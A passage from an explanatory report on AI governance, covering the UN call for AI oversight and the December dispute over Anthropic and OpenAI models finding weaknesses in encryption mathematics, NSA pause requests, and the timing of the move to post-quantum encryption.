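Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Although that would be quick for diplomacy, a year is a long time in AI development. At Epoch AI's rate, a capability that cost $1 million when he spoke would cost about $77,000 by his deadline.

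### The dispute over AI and cryptography

Encryption protects payments, passwords and medical records as they cross the internet. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about weaknesses in some of the mathematics behind encryption. Researchers at the two companies had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. The companies said they saw no immediate threat to the public and that the weaknesses did not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which cryptographers designed to withstand quantum computers. They had told the American government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods.

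Reports differ on whether the companies then stopped. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) says that the American government asked them to pause this work, and that it was unclear whether all of them had. Some intelligence officials feared that China could steal the work. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused. The joint statement doesn't mention a pause.

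The National Security Agency (NSA), the American code-breaking agency, was also considering longer-term rules. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* reports that the rules might require security clearances for sensitive research and make it harder for commercial AI users to find weaknesses in encryption.

One country can keep such a discovery secret only until someone elsewhere makes it too. Two companies had already found weaknesses separately, so others may be close. If three foreign laboratories each had a 20% chance per year of finding them, the chance that at least one would succeed within a year would be 49%.

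The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026), supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. She has a commercial interest in the field, having co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but the companies make the same point in their own statement. In the 1990s the American government limited exports of encryption software, and Kapoor and Narayanan recall that court rulings and later government decisions eventually undid those limits.

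A short pause could still be useful. VandeHei reports that the companies had not broken the encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. If they don't take that last step, spies will have no finished attack to steal. How much the delay helps depends on how quickly everyone else changes their encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to take several years to move their own systems to the new standards, but now intend to finish in the first half of 2027. Many hospitals and government agencies will probably take longer.

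Any country can adopt the new encryption standards without American permission, because the US standards institute, NIST, publishes them. But a country can't protect all of its communications alone. If a foreign bank still uses the old encryption, messages between it and a bank that has switched remain at risk. Spies may also have recorded encrypted messages years ago, which they could read as soon as an attack on the old encryption works.

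Other governments may have had less time to prepare. According to VandeHei, the companies and the American government had been discussing the problem privately since the summer, but the NSA issued its public warning only on 2 December. Unless American officials had told them privately, other governments lost several months when they could have started replacing their encryption. As with access to Claude Mythos, early warning depended partly on a country's relationship with the United States and its AI companies.
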